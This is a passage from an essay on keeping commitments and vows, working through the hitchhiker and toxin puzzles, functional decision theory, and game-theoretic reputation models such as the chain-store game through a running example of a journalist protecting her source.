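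When the agent also announced probabilities for the first step and for a point halfway to the deadline, the recipient's losses fell dramatically for maintenance commitments but much less for achievement commitments. But the agent must then keep to its announced timetable, which leaves it less room to change its plans.

If the official plans to leave the country in December, he is in the walker's position. If Ana names him in January, he can still hire a lawyer and keep his job for a while, but by late November he may already have resigned and sold his flat. Being told that his name will probably still be secret at the end of the year doesn't tell him when the risk is greatest. It would help him more to know that a court will question her in June, and that she expects little danger before or after the hearing.

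### Can an unlucky failure count as a kept promise?

Suppose Ana promised the official at least a 99% chance that she would stay silent and followed a policy that gave him that chance, but his name came out anyway and he is now in prison. On Durfee and Singh's account, she has kept her commitment, though the official may find this hard to accept.

The account seems right about a case where a burglar breaks into Ana's safe and finds the name, because she did what she had promised and the burglary was outside her control. It also seems right about the opposite case, where she left her notes on her desk all year and nobody happened to read them, because she failed to protect the official even though his name stayed secret.

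But treating a vow as a probabilistic commitment works badly when the failure is Ana's own act. In Durfee and Singh's crowd example, a robot that has promised a probability of 0.5 may choose at random whether to go to the switch. By the same rule, Ana could put 100 tickets in a hat, one of them marked, and sell the official's name if she drew the marked one. If she drew it and sold the name, she would have honoured a commitment of 0.99, but nobody would say she had kept a vow of silence.

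An overall probability also does not show what an agent would do under pressure. Ana would almost certainly defy a court order, and Ben, the gardening writer, was unlikely to receive one, so both would honour a commitment to stay silent with probability 0.99. To tell them apart, a source would have to ask for a conditional promise, such as a probability of at least 0.98 of silence given a court order, which only Ana could honour.

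The official also can't see what policy Ana was following, only that his name came out. Suppose he was 95% confident that she would honour a commitment of 0.99, and thought that a less faithful journalist had a 20% chance of failing. After one failure, his confidence that she was faithful should fall to about 49%. Even if Ana did everything she promised, he has good reason to trust her less, unless she can show him how she protected his name.

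## Does an agent gain from being predicted to keep her word?

Ana gained from the official's prediction that she would keep silent. If he had expected her to name him, he would probably have kept his documents, and she would have had no story. But keeping silent may put her in jail for a month. By the time a judge threatens her, she has already published the story, and nothing she says in court can undo that. People in this position want others to predict that they will keep their word, but may later want to break it.

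### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying in the desert when a driver stops. He will take her to the city if she agrees to pay him $1,000 from a cash machine there. He can't make her pay once they arrive, but he can usually tell whether someone is lying. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) value her rescue at $1,000,000 and set the driver's accuracy at 99%.

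In the city, the traveller gains nothing by paying, because the driver has already saved her. But if she knows in the desert that she will reason this way later, she can't honestly say that she will pay, and the driver will probably leave without her.

Suppose the driver correctly predicts with probability p what she would do in the city, and rescues her only if he predicts that she would pay. If we count death as zero, her prospects in dollars are

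If she would pay: p × 999,000

If she would not pay: (1 − p) × 1,000,000

The first is larger whenever p is above 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 0.50025.

| Driver's accuracy | Average value if she would pay | Average value if she would not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $499,500 | $500,000 |
| 0.60 | $599,400 | $400,000 |
| 0.75 | $749,250 | $250,000 |
| 0.99 | $989,010 | $10,000 |

The driver's predictions therefore need to be only slightly better than a coin toss, and he can even be far too trusting. If he rescued 91% of the people who would pay and 90% of those who would not, the payers would still do better, averaging $909,090 compared with $900,000 for the non-payers.

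The threshold is this low because the payment is a thousandth of what the rescue is worth. Suppose the official's documents are worth 40 to Ana, and she expects to spend a month in jail, with a utility of −30, if she keeps his name secret. If the official predicts correctly with probability p, her expected utility is 10p if she would keep silent and 40 × (1 − p) if she would talk. She therefore gains from being steadfast only if his predictions are more than 80% accurate.

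### The toxin puzzle

Unlike the driver, who wants his $1,000, the billionaire in *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) does not care what you do. The billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account hours before it is time to drink. You are free to change your mind after that.

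You would happily be ill for a day for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will already either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. Since you know this tonight, it is hard to see how you could intend to drink. You can't plan to form the intention and then drop it, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. The contract also forbids creating a separate reason to drink, for example by promising someone else that you will or by hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't. Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe.

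An agent can gain from a sincere intention even if the scanner is imperfect. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, models the offer with a fallible lie detector and reports estimates that real ones are right about 70 to 80% of the time. At 75% accuracy, a sincere intention would earn $750,000 on average, and falsely claiming to have one would earn $250,000. However, Wapner considers the best action under his model irrational, so the model is no use to a rational player.

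Kavka mentions that a promise to yourself would work for the "strange people" who are too proud to let themselves off one. Someone who could make a vow in Liberman's strict sense, where only accident or impossibility excuses breaking it, would therefore collect the million and be ill for a day. *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) describes the hope that a resolute promise to oneself could create a reason to drink where none existed. That hope meets the difficulty Hobbes raised about private vows, because tomorrow afternoon you will have an excellent motive to release yourself.

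### Following a plan that was worth making

*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports that most philosophers think an ordinary rational person could not form the intention to drink the toxin just by deciding to. It names David Gauthier and Edward McClennen as the most prominent dissenters. McClennen proposes resolute choice, in which a person adopts the plan that looks best at the start and then follows it, even if a different act looks better when the time comes.

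Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues for a similar conclusion from a story about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better if they harvested together. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once his crops are in, he has nothing to gain by returning the neighbour's help. If he considers only the consequences of each act as it comes up, the neighbour will foresee that he won't return the help, and both will harvest alone. Gauthier thinks such a farmer is deliberating badly, because we should judge a way of deliberating by everything it does for a person's life, including the assurances it lets him give.

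Gauthier thinks that when the time comes to keep an assurance, a person should compare how her life will go if she keeps it with how it would have gone if she had never given it. If keeping it leaves her better off, she should keep it, even if breaking it would now be better still. A buyer who offers $100 for something he values that highly, and later realises that the seller would have taken $50, should still pay the $100. If keeping the assurance would leave her worse off, it has proved foolish, and she should do whatever is now best for her.

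By this test you should drink the toxin, because being ill with a million dollars is better than never having had the offer. Gauthier adds that most people would agree to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to release the toxin into their mouths in the morning, if that were the only way to win the money. Deciding to drink would win the same amount more comfortably.

The test also gives Ana's vow a limit. With documents worth 40 and a month in jail costing 30, she is still 10 better off than if she had never given the official her word, so she should keep silent. If the judge threatens two months, at a cost of 60, she would be 20 worse off, and the test no longer tells her to keep silent. An official who knew that she reasoned like this would expect her to name him once her silence cost more than his documents had been worth to her. (Gauthier deliberately leaves morality out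 of his argument, so she might still owe the official her silence.)

Michael Bratman would not drink the toxin. As Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending*, he rejects resolute choice because it prevents people from responding when they come to rank their options differently. He also rejects the opposite view, "sophistication", because people should sometimes keep to their plans despite such a change. Bratman's *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999) instead proposes a "no-regret" condition. Roughly, a person should keep to a plan if, looking back once it is over, she would be glad that she had. Ben may badly want a cigarette tonight, but he will later be glad that he refused it. Someone who drinks the toxin will later wish that he hadn't, so the condition does not support drinking it.

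Bratman adds his restriction to avoid something like "rule-worship", the fault of following a generally useful rule even when doing so plainly does no good. He conjectures that McClennen's unrestricted view may still suit artificial planners with limited resources. For people, Bratman's restriction explains why vows against temptation make sense. It is less useful to the hitchhiker, because if she cares only about money, she will never regret keeping the $1,000.

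### Binding oneself without wanting to follow through

Causal decision theorists think the traveller should bind herself if she can, for example by signing an enforceable contract in the desert, because that would cause the driver to rescue her. But if the driver rescues her without a contract, they think she should keep the money, because paying wouldn't bring about anything she wants.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, defends the general principle behind this advice, that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. He imagines that a robber threatens to kill Parfit's children unless Parfit opens his safe. Parfit takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who sees him take it, realises that threats are now pointless. While the drug lasts, Parfit burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking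 the drug was rational, but burning the manuscripts surely was not, even though it resulted from a disposition worth having.

Parfit also doubts that being trustworthy always benefits a person for as long as Gauthier's argument requires. It helps her while she is negotiating an agreement, but she would do better still if she could then stop being trustworthy just long enough to break her promise secretly.

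In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) suggests applying causal decision theory separately to acts and to character. On this view, the traveller should be the sort of person who pays, even though paying is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued, against earlier causal decision theorists, that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice if, by its own standards, people should stop following it as soon as they can.

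Both sides agree that people who pay usually do better, so much of the dispute is about which acts count as rational. The answer still matters to the driver, because he should predict that the traveller won't pay if she believes that paying is irrational and always does what she believes is rational. She benefits from MacAskill's advice only if she is honest enough to pay despite that belief.

### Functional decision theory

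Functional decision theory is meant to make paying rational without any contract or drug. An agent who follows it treats her choice as the output of a fixed decision procedure and asks which output would have the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both add the same numbers, they give the same answer, although neither affects the other.

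If the driver makes his prediction by working out how the traveller reasons, her reasoning determines both his prediction and what she does in the city. She therefore doesn't assume that he would still have rescued her if she refused to pay. She compares $989,010 with $10,000, and pays.

The theory gives the same answer in a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about prediction. An agent sees two transparent boxes, one containing $1,000 and the other $1,000,000. A reliable predictor filled the second box only because she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Leaving the $1,000 corresponds to paying the driver, but most people who discuss the puzzle think the agent should take both boxes. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, gives the usual defence, that almost everyone who irrationally takes one box gets a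 million dollars, while most of those who rationally take both get $1,000.

Functional decision theory requires the agent to imagine a fixed procedure giving a different output from the one it actually gives. This is the problem of logical counterfactuals, which also arises for the program choosing between two banknotes. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have not solved it.

MacAskill raises a difficulty closer to ordinary promises. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to leave the $1,000 and the English tend to take it. She is not working out how anyone reasons, so under the theory her success should count as a mere correlation, and the agent should take both boxes, as under causal decision theory. The official is rather like this predictor, because he relies on Ana's record and on how rarely journalists name their sources.

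In the discussion after MacAskill's critique, the researcher Abram Demski replies that the connection between a choice and its prediction can be partial. Suppose a Scot chooses as she does because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If she chose differently, those 10% might have done so too, which would slightly change the evidence about Scots, but perhaps not enough to affect the prediction. So whether Ana should keep silent under functional decision theory depends on how closely the official's prediction reflects the way she would actually reason in court, and she may have little idea how closely it does.

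### The bomb case

MacAskill's main objection is an example in which you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take the box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago simulated your choice. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted that you would take Right, and nothing in it if she predicted that you would take Left. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, and you can see the bomb. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn what you did.

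Functional decision theory recommends taking Left. If your decision procedure gave that answer, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and put nothing in that box, saving you $100. MacAskill finds this absurd, because you already know what will happen if you take either box.

The theory's defenders assess your prospects before the predictor fills the boxes. Suppose avoiding the fire is worth $10 million to you. If you are disposed to take Left even when you see a bomb, the chance of burning costs you 10⁷/10²⁴ dollars on average, far less than a cent. If you are disposed to take Right, you will almost certainly pay $100. Demski compares a person who takes Left and burns to a gambler who loses an excellent bet. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) likewise objects that critics look only at the single failure and ignore the cases in which the disposition saves money.

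The comparison with a gambler shows that the disposition was worth having, which MacAskill could accept. But the gambler can't take back his bet once he has lost, whereas you can still take Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) proposes seeing theories of this kind as about cooperation with one's past self, so that taking Left is an act of loyalty to an earlier plan. That makes the choice easier to understand, but few people would think they owed an earlier self this much.

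Another participant in the discussion points out that the case also leaves unclear what the simulation saw. If it saw a bomb too, you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulation. If you are the simulation, choosing Left does you no harm and saves the real person $100. Someone who cares only about herself would still choose Right, because the choice matters to her only if she is real.

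### Can the unwanted circumstance have probability zero?

Suppose instead that the predictor never makes mistakes. The probability that the agent will see a bomb is then 0 if she would take Left on seeing it and 1 if she would take Right. When she makes a vow about the boxes, she can't leave the bomb out on the grounds that it has probability zero, because the probability is zero only if she has vowed to take Left.

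LessWrong's *Pre-Commitment* (2021), an entry in an online forum's reference pages, suggests that an agent can vow to respond in a certain way to information, such as the sight of a bomb, even if an accurate predictor would never let her receive it. The idea of forming an intention so as never to have to act on it is older. In Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), a nation sincerely intends to retaliate against a nuclear attack in order to deter one.

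If the predictor can make mistakes, the probability is not zero for either kind of agent, and its size matters. If the fire counts as a $10 million loss, a disposition to take Left is worth having only if the predictor is wrong less than about once in 100,000 cases. If the predictor is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the disposition costs $10,000 on average to save $100. An agent who rounded both error rates down to zero would miss this difference.

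She should also allow for the possibility that the predictor is a fraud. Suppose there was a one in a million chance that the "predictor" merely tossed a coin to decide whether to plant a bomb. If an agent who is disposed to take Left then sees a bomb, the odds that it came from a fraud and not from a genuine predictor's mistake are

(0.000001 × 0.5) / 10⁻²⁴ = 5 × 10¹⁷ to 1

A coin toss did not depend on how she would choose, so she no longer has her original reason for taking Left. MacAskill stipulates that there is no fraud in his example, but a real agent who gave fraud probability zero could never reach this conclusion, whatever she saw.

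Under Demski's method, she would not change her mind so easily, because she would evaluate each policy using the original odds. The risk of fraud costs her 0.0000005 × $10,000,000 = $5, which is less than $100, so she should still take Left. If the chance of fraud were 1 in 10,000, the risk would cost her $500 and she should take Right. Either way, her doubt about the predictor matters far more than its stated error rate.

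Gauthier changed his mind about whether people should act on a disposition when it fails to prevent what it was meant to prevent. Parfit asked him to imagine two men on a desert island. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb in order to enslave the other, who makes himself disposed to ignore threats. The first man can see this and has no reason to threaten him again, but in a momentary lapse he threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die. Gauthier later held that a person need not act on a disposition once he has learned that acquiring it made his life worse. Parfit replied that the disposition might have saved the man's life the year before. Acquiring it would then have made his life better overall, so under Gauthier's revised view, he should still refuse to give up the coconut and die.

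It seems right to give up the coconut, and to take Right in the bomb case, because by then keeping to the disposition helps nobody. Ana's position is different. Suppose the prosecutor asks judges to jail only journalists he thinks will talk, so that her vow makes jail unlikely, but he misjudges her and she is jailed. She is still bound by her promise, and her silence still protects the official. She therefore has a reason to keep silent that the person facing the bomb lacks, and she can recognise it without accepting functional decision theory. But she should not have given jail probability zero when she made the vow, because she would then have had no reason to find a lawyer.

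## How much does a small doubt about a commitment matter in a game?

The driver in the desert and the predictor with the boxes only had to guess what an agent would do. A prosecutor deciding whether to take Ana to court has interests of his own, and she can try to change what he expects. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If a house buyer there says "$16,000, cross my heart", the seller can only accept or lose the sale, so whoever commits first wins. But if they bargain by letter, the seller may have signed a binding demand for $19,000 before the buyer's letter arrives, and then there is no sale.

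A commitment of this kind therefore works only if the other side learns of it in time and believes it. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, describes Schelling's view that bargaining is a struggle to convince others that one is committed. Schelling adds that both sides may be unsure how strong a commitment is, and that an opponent can attack it by argument. A prosecutor who persuaded Ana that her vow never covered court orders would have released her from it without offering her anything.

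### A threat that nobody believes

Suppose a chain of shops is the only seller in a town, and a rival is deciding whether to open there. The chain threatens to start a price war if he does. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, study a game with payoffs like these:

| What happens | Rival's payoff | Chain's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
| The rival opens and the chain shares the market | 0.5 | 0 |
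| The rival opens and the chain starts a price war | −0.5 | −1 |

Once the rival has opened, the chain does better by sharing the market than by fighting. The rival can work this out, so he ignores the threat and opens. Ana would be in the chain's position if she cared only about her own comfort. Silence after a court order would put her in jail, so she would talk, and a prosecutor who knew this would seek the order regardless of her vow.

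A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own plan. In one equilibrium of this game, the rival opens and the chain shares. In another, the chain plans to fight and the rival stays out. The chain couldn't do better by changing that plan, because the price war never happens and planning one doesn't reduce the chain's profit.

### Events that the prediction rules out

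When the rival is expected to stay out, a price war is an off-path event, meaning it has probability zero if everybody follows the predicted plans. Expected utility gives such events no weight, so a plan can include an absurd response to one and still count as best. The game theorist Reinhard Selten therefore required each player's plan to be best from every point in the game onwards, including points the players expect never to reach. The chain's plan to fight fails this requirement.

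The requirement is harder to apply when players don't know whom they are facing. Suppose two rivals in different towns decide in turn whether to challenge the chain. Both think there is a 2/3 chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it would rather fight than share once a rival has opened. A "weak" chain has the payoffs in the table. Kreps and Wilson consider a prediction in which the first rival opens and the chain shares the market with him whether it is strong or weak. The second rival then stays out, but he would have opened if the chain had fought the first.

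Whether this prediction makes sense depends entirely on how the second rival would interpret a price war. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what he would then believe, because he gave a price war probability zero. If his credence that the chain is strong would fall to 1/4, he would be right to open, and even a strong chain would be right to avoid fighting the first rival.

For such cases, Selten supposes that every player has a small chance of making each possible mistake, or tremble. No move then has probability zero, so Bayes' rule always gives an answer, and the theorist looks at where the answers settle as the mistakes become rarer. Kreps and Wilson use a related but easier-to-apply idea, sequential equilibrium. At every point, each player must have credences about what has happened so far, following Bayes' rule wherever it applies, and a plan that is best from then on given those credences.

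These methods ensure that a player has a credence after an off-path event, but they do not always determine its value. If strong and weak chains fight by mistake equally often, the second rival's credence stays at 2/3. For it to fall to 1/4, weak chains must fight by mistake six times as often as strong ones. The relative frequencies of the mistakes play the same role here as the second function in a lexicographic probability. Kreps and Wilson accept that the strange prediction is a sequential equilibrium, but they reject it as not very sensible because a strong chain seems at least as likely to fight as a weak one. They are relying on a judgment about chains and price wars that cannot be derived from the mathematics alone.

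### One chance in a thousand

Now suppose the chain has shops in 100 towns and faces a different rival in each, one town at a time. Every rival sees what happened to the earlier ones. Selten showed that if everybody is certain the chain is weak, it will never fight. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so it shares. The rival in the town before knows that a price war could not affect the last town, so the chain will not fight him either, and he opens. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 100 rivals open. Selten called this the chain-store paradox, because it seems obvious that the chain should fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest.

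Kreps and Wilson changed one assumption by having the rivals begin with a small credence that the chain is strong. Game theorists often distinguish a committed type, who is certain to follow a given rule whatever the payoff, from a strategic type, who chooses the action with the best payoff at each point. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, the strong chain fights every rival who opens, as a committed type would, although it is not literally committed, since it gains from fighting.

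Let p be the probability a rival assigns to the chain being strong, and let b be his payoff if he opens and the chain shares. Here b is 0.5. If the chain fights, he gets b − 1.

1. In the last town, a weak chain shares. The rival expects b − p from opening, so he stays out only if p is above b.
2. In the town before, suppose p is below b. If a weak chain always fought there, a price war would tell the last rival nothing, he would open anyway, and the chain would have fought for no reason.
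3. If a weak chain never fought there, a price war would prove that the chain was strong. A weak chain would then want to fight, because it would frighten off the last rival.
4. A weak chain therefore fights some of the time, just often enough that a price war raises the last rival's credence to exactly b. By Bayes' rule, the total probability of a price war must be p/b.
5. The rival in that town stays out if this probability is above b, which means that p is above b².

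Each additional town multiplies the threshold by b again. With n towns left, the rival stays out if his credence is above bⁿ.

| Towns left | Credence needed to keep a rival out, if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | about 3% |
| 10 | just under 0.1% |
| 20 | about 1 in a million |

With a credence of 0.1%, rivals stay out as long as ten or more towns remain. A weak chain with 100 towns then keeps the first 91 to itself, which is worth 2 × 91 = 182, and its expected payoff from the last nine is zero. If the rivals' credence had been zero, it would have earned nothing in any town. As the number of towns grows, a weak chain's average payoff per town approaches 2 for any positive credence, but stays at 0 if the credence is zero.

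A small doubt about whether an agent is committed changes little in this game, unlike a small doubt about whether she is merely strategic, which can change the outcome almost completely. If the rivals were 99.9% sure that the chain was strong, instead of completely sure, they would still stay out.

If Ana expects to face a long series of prosecutors, and each thinks she might be the kind of journalist who never talks, she may go to jail rather than talk to the first one, even if she has no scruples. Her editor, who counted in her favour each time she stayed silent, would have to give less weight to the times when she still had a reputation to protect.

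Selten's result may not hold even if every rival knows that the chain is weak. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the observation that each rival could still be unsure whether the others know it, and so fear that the chain will fight him to impress the others. Selten's argument requires everyone to know that the chain is weak, to know that everyone else knows it, and so on without end.

The rival may have a reputation too. In a second version of the game, one rival faces the chain repeatedly, and the chain is unsure whether he is the kind who would open even if the chain were certain to fight. Each side then keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in first, even if both are almost sure at the start that they will lose money in the short run. A prosecutor known for never dropping a case could get into this kind of contest with Ana.

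### Where would a committed type come from?

These results may seem to depend on a slightly irrational player whom the theorist has added for convenience. Weinstein and Yildiz (2012), in *Reputation without Commitment in Finitely-Repeated Games*, note that researchers have sometimes called such players "crazy" types. They discuss a well-known example in which two people play the following game a fixed number of times.

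| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 5 each | 0 for you, 6 for the other |
| You defect | 6 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

If both players are certain to be strategic, they defect in every round, by the same backward reasoning as in the chain store game. But in a long game, two strategic players will cooperate in all but a few rounds if there is a small chance that the first player is committed to tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move.

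Weinstein and Yildiz prove that a "twin" can replace any such committed type. The twin is free to do anything and maximises the sum of her payoffs from each round, but her unusual beliefs about those payoffs make the committed plan the only reasonable one. The construction requires players who don't know their own payoffs, so it may not apply to Ana, who presumably knows whether she minds going to jail.

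But they also prove that, in games that players can solve by repeatedly eliminating bad acts, a reputation has no effect if everyone is sure that the payoffs are very close to the standard ones. For Ana's reputation to have an effect, the prosecutor therefore needs some credence, possibly tiny, that she is quite different from most people. Suspecting that she values her word slightly more than they do is not enough.

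### How many tests does it take?

Kreps and Wilson's game ends after the last town, but Drew Fudenberg and David Levine studied games that can continue indefinitely, in which one long-lived player meets a series of opponents who each care only about their own turn. Jehiel and Samuelson (2011) summarise the result in *Reputation with Analogical Reasoning*. Suppose there is some chance that the long-lived player is a committed type who always acts the same way. A strategic player who is patient enough can then guarantee herself roughly what she would get by always acting like that type, with her opponents responding as well as they can.

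The reason is a limit on how often she can surprise people. Suppose each prosecutor takes Ana to court unless he thinks there is at least a probability q of 0.8 that she will keep silent. They begin with a credence μ of 0.01 that she is committed to silence, and she does in fact keep silent every time. A prosecutor who takes her to court must have given silence a probability below 0.8. When she keeps silent, Bayes' rule divides the credence that she is committed by that probability, so it grows by a factor of more than 1/0.8 = 1.25. It can never exceed 1, so the number of prosecutors who take her to court is at most

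ln μ / ln q = ln 0.01 / ln 0.8 ≈ 20.6

At most 20 prosecutors will therefore try. The editor earlier assumed that Ana gives way 20% of the time if she is not firm, but this calculation requires no assumption about how a strategic Ana behaves.

Lowering the initial credence raises the limit only slowly. At one in a million, the limit is 61 prosecutors, about three times as many. At zero, ln μ is minus infinity, so there is no limit, and prosecutors will keep taking her to court however many have failed.

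The formula doesn't determine when the 20 hearings will happen, so Ana also has to be patient. If the 20 come first and each hearing matters 1% less to her than the one before, those 20 make up about 18% of everything at stake for her. If each matters only 0.1% less, they make up about 2%.

The limit also applies only if people see what she does when they distrust her. A prosecutor who takes her to court finds out whether she talks, but a source who distrusts her keeps his documents, so nobody learns whether she would have protected him. If nobody trusts a journalist at the start, she may never get the chance to show that she is trustworthy.

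In Jehiel and Samuelson's own model, opponents assume that each type of player takes a given action at a constant rate. In one of their examples, taxpayers will be honest if they think the government audits at least four-fifths of returns. When the record makes audits look slightly too rare, taxpayers cheat, and the government foresees this and audits them. When audits look common enough, taxpayers are honest, and the government saves the expense of auditing. A very patient government earns close to 4 per round, compared with 3.2 if taxpayers fully understood its strategy. An editor who looked only at how often Ana had kept her promises could make a similar mistake, because Ana might break only the promises she gained most by breaking.

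### A reputation for keeping one's word

The committed types in Fudenberg and Levine's result behave the same way every time, but people who keep their word do different things on different occasions because they promise different things. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, model this with an honest type, who chooses what to announce and then does it whenever it turns out to be feasible. An opportunistic type can announce one thing and do another. Later observers see only whether the player did what she announced each time. The honest type resembles someone who makes vows in Liberman's strict sense, where only accident or impossibility excuses breaking them.

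In their example, a firm learns each day whether high quality will be cheap or expensive to produce, and the two are equally likely. It then announces what it will supply, and a customer decides whether to trust it. Each cell lists the firm's payoff first and the customer's second.

| | Customer trusts | Customer does not |
|---|---|---|
| High quality on a cheap day | 1, 2 | −1, 0 |
| High quality on an expensive day | −1, 2 | −3, 0 |
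| Low quality on any day | 2, −3 | 0, 0 |

A firm known for always supplying high quality would earn 1 on cheap days and −1 on expensive ones, an average of 0. A firm known for honesty can announce high quality on cheap days and low quality on expensive ones. Customers believe it, so they buy on cheap days and stay away on expensive ones, and the firm averages 0.5. A reputation for honesty is worth more here because the firm can adapt its promises to circumstances that customers never see.

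The firm can be sure of this benefit only if some acts are occasionally impossible. If it can always supply either quality, there are equilibria in which it earns 0 whether it is honest or not. For example, even an honest firm might never announce high quality in equilibrium, because customers could take the announcement as a sign of dishonesty. If the firm can sometimes supply only high quality, perhaps because inspectors are visiting, an honest firm must sometimes announce it, so customers can't draw that conclusion.

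The theorem requires every non-empty set of acts to have some chance of being the feasible set. When the player makes her announcement, either she must know exactly which acts are feasible, or every act that still looks possible must have some chance of proving impossible. She must also be patient, and her information about what is feasible must nearly always be correct. Under these conditions, both honest and opportunistic players earn almost as much in every equilibrium as they would if they could bind themselves to the best act each time.

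She needs good information because bad luck damages a reputation. Suppose that when both qualities look feasible, high quality proves impossible 2% of the time and low quality 1%. If customers expect an honest firm to announce low quality then, they expect it to keep its word 99% of the time. A firm that announces high quality and always does its best will keep its word only 98% of the time. Its record will gradually look less like an honest firm's, although it has never broken a promise it could have kept. This does not happen in Fudenberg and Levine's games, because a player who acts exactly like the committed type never becomes less likely, on average, to be taken for one.

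Reputations can work less well when observers see more, as an example from Fudenberg and colleagues shows. When observers can see every past announcement and act, there is an equilibrium in which an opportunistic player earns 1.75, although binding herself would bring her almost 2. To build a reputation for honesty, she must keep her word and also make the promises an honest player would make, which may not suit her. Ana might likewise have to make and keep vows that don't suit her if she wanted sources to trust her.

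### When nobody can see how committed you are

Ana may know how much jail time it would take to make her talk, while the people she deals with do not. In *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026), this kind of private knowledge is worth nothing. In the main example, a borrower offers an investor an interest rate r. The investor chooses an amount i to invest, which costs him i + i²/2, and the project brings the borrower 2i. She can then repay the loan with interest, or default and let a court give the investor everything she owns. The more she owns, the more she would lose by defaulting, so the more committed she is to repaying.

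If the investor knows she owns at least 0.75, she can credibly offer 50% interest. He invests 0.5 and she earns 0.25. If he knows she owns only 0.1, the highest rate she can credibly offer is about 9%, and she earns about 0.083.

Now suppose he can't tell whether she is the richer or the poorer borrower, but thinks there is an 80% chance that she is the richer one. It seems both could offer 50%. He would invest 0.2, allowing for the chance of default. The richer borrower would repay and earn 0.1, and the poorer one would default and earn 0.3.

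This arrangement fails if investors interpret unexpected offers by the Intuitive Criterion of In-Koo Cho and David Kreps. Roughly, after an unexpected offer, the investor should rule out any borrower who could not gain from it whatever the investor believed, as long as some other borrower could. Consider an offer of slightly under 20%. An investor who was sure of repayment would invest slightly under 0.2. The poorer borrower would default anyway, so the lower rate would not help her, and the slightly smaller loan would leave her worse off. The richer borrower would earn about 0.16 instead of 0.1. The investor should therefore conclude that the offer comes from the richer borrower, which gives her a reason to abandon the original arrangement.

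The only remaining outcome is that both borrowers offer 9% and earn 0.083, which is worse for them and the investor than the arrangement that collapsed. Li proves the general result for one-off contracts, assuming that more committed people have less tempting ways out, that it costs more to give the other side stronger incentives, and that some technical conditions hold. In every equilibrium that satisfies the Intuitive Criterion, everyone earns what the least committed type would earn if her type were known.

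The result does not depend on how likely the least committed type is, as long as the chance is above zero. If the investor were certain that the borrower was rich, she would earn 0.25, but if he thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that she was the poorer type, she would earn 0.083. A tiny chance of weak commitment therefore stops a highly committed player from gaining anything by her commitment, whereas in the chain-store game a tiny chance of commitment lets an uncommitted player profit as if she were committed.

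I find the jump in Li's game harder to believe than the one in Kreps and Wilson's.

With a chance of one in a million, the lower offer that breaks up the 50% arrangement gains the richer borrower less than a millionth of a unit. Few real borrowers would bother to make that offer, and few investors would draw the right conclusion from it. Li also notes that earlier writers on repeated relationships reached the opposite conclusion about private information, and suggests that the difference comes from the repetition or from how they chose among equilibria.

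The practical lesson is more plausible. Li argues that disclosing information about borrowers helps only if it sometimes rules out the worst case, and predicts that a borrower with a credit rating will get the terms suited to the weakest borrower in her rating band. Similarly, a journalists' association that expelled members who named their sources could help Ana more than another sincere assurance from her, because a less committed journalist could give the same one.

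### Commitments that others see imperfectly

Suppose Ana can deposit money with a lawyer, who will give it away if she talks. The prosecutor receives a report on whether she has made the deposit, and the report is wrong only 1% of the time. If he is already certain that she has made it, he will dismiss a report that she hasn't as one of the errors, so she could skip the deposit and still deter him. He can work this out, so he can't reasonably be certain that she has made it. If he is instead certain that she hasn't, he will dismiss a report that she has, so she has no reason to make it.

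The economist Kyle Bagwell showed in 1995 that a slight error of this kind can remove the whole value of a commitment. The cause is the same as in the case of the official, who could learn nothing from the police search because he had assigned probability zero to a breach.

Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, apply the idea to the chain-store game. Their tough chain can bind itself to a plan for every town, and it chooses the most profitable plan rather than fighting because it likes price wars. The rivals see the plan with a small chance of error, and their initial credence that the chain is tough is too low to deter a rival in a single town. Adolph and Wolfstetter prove that every rival enters the market and the chain never fights.

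Suppose, on the contrary, that the tough chain's plan included some price wars, and consider the last town where it would fight.

1. Rivals in all later towns will open anyway, so a price war here deters nobody afterwards. A weak chain would therefore share.
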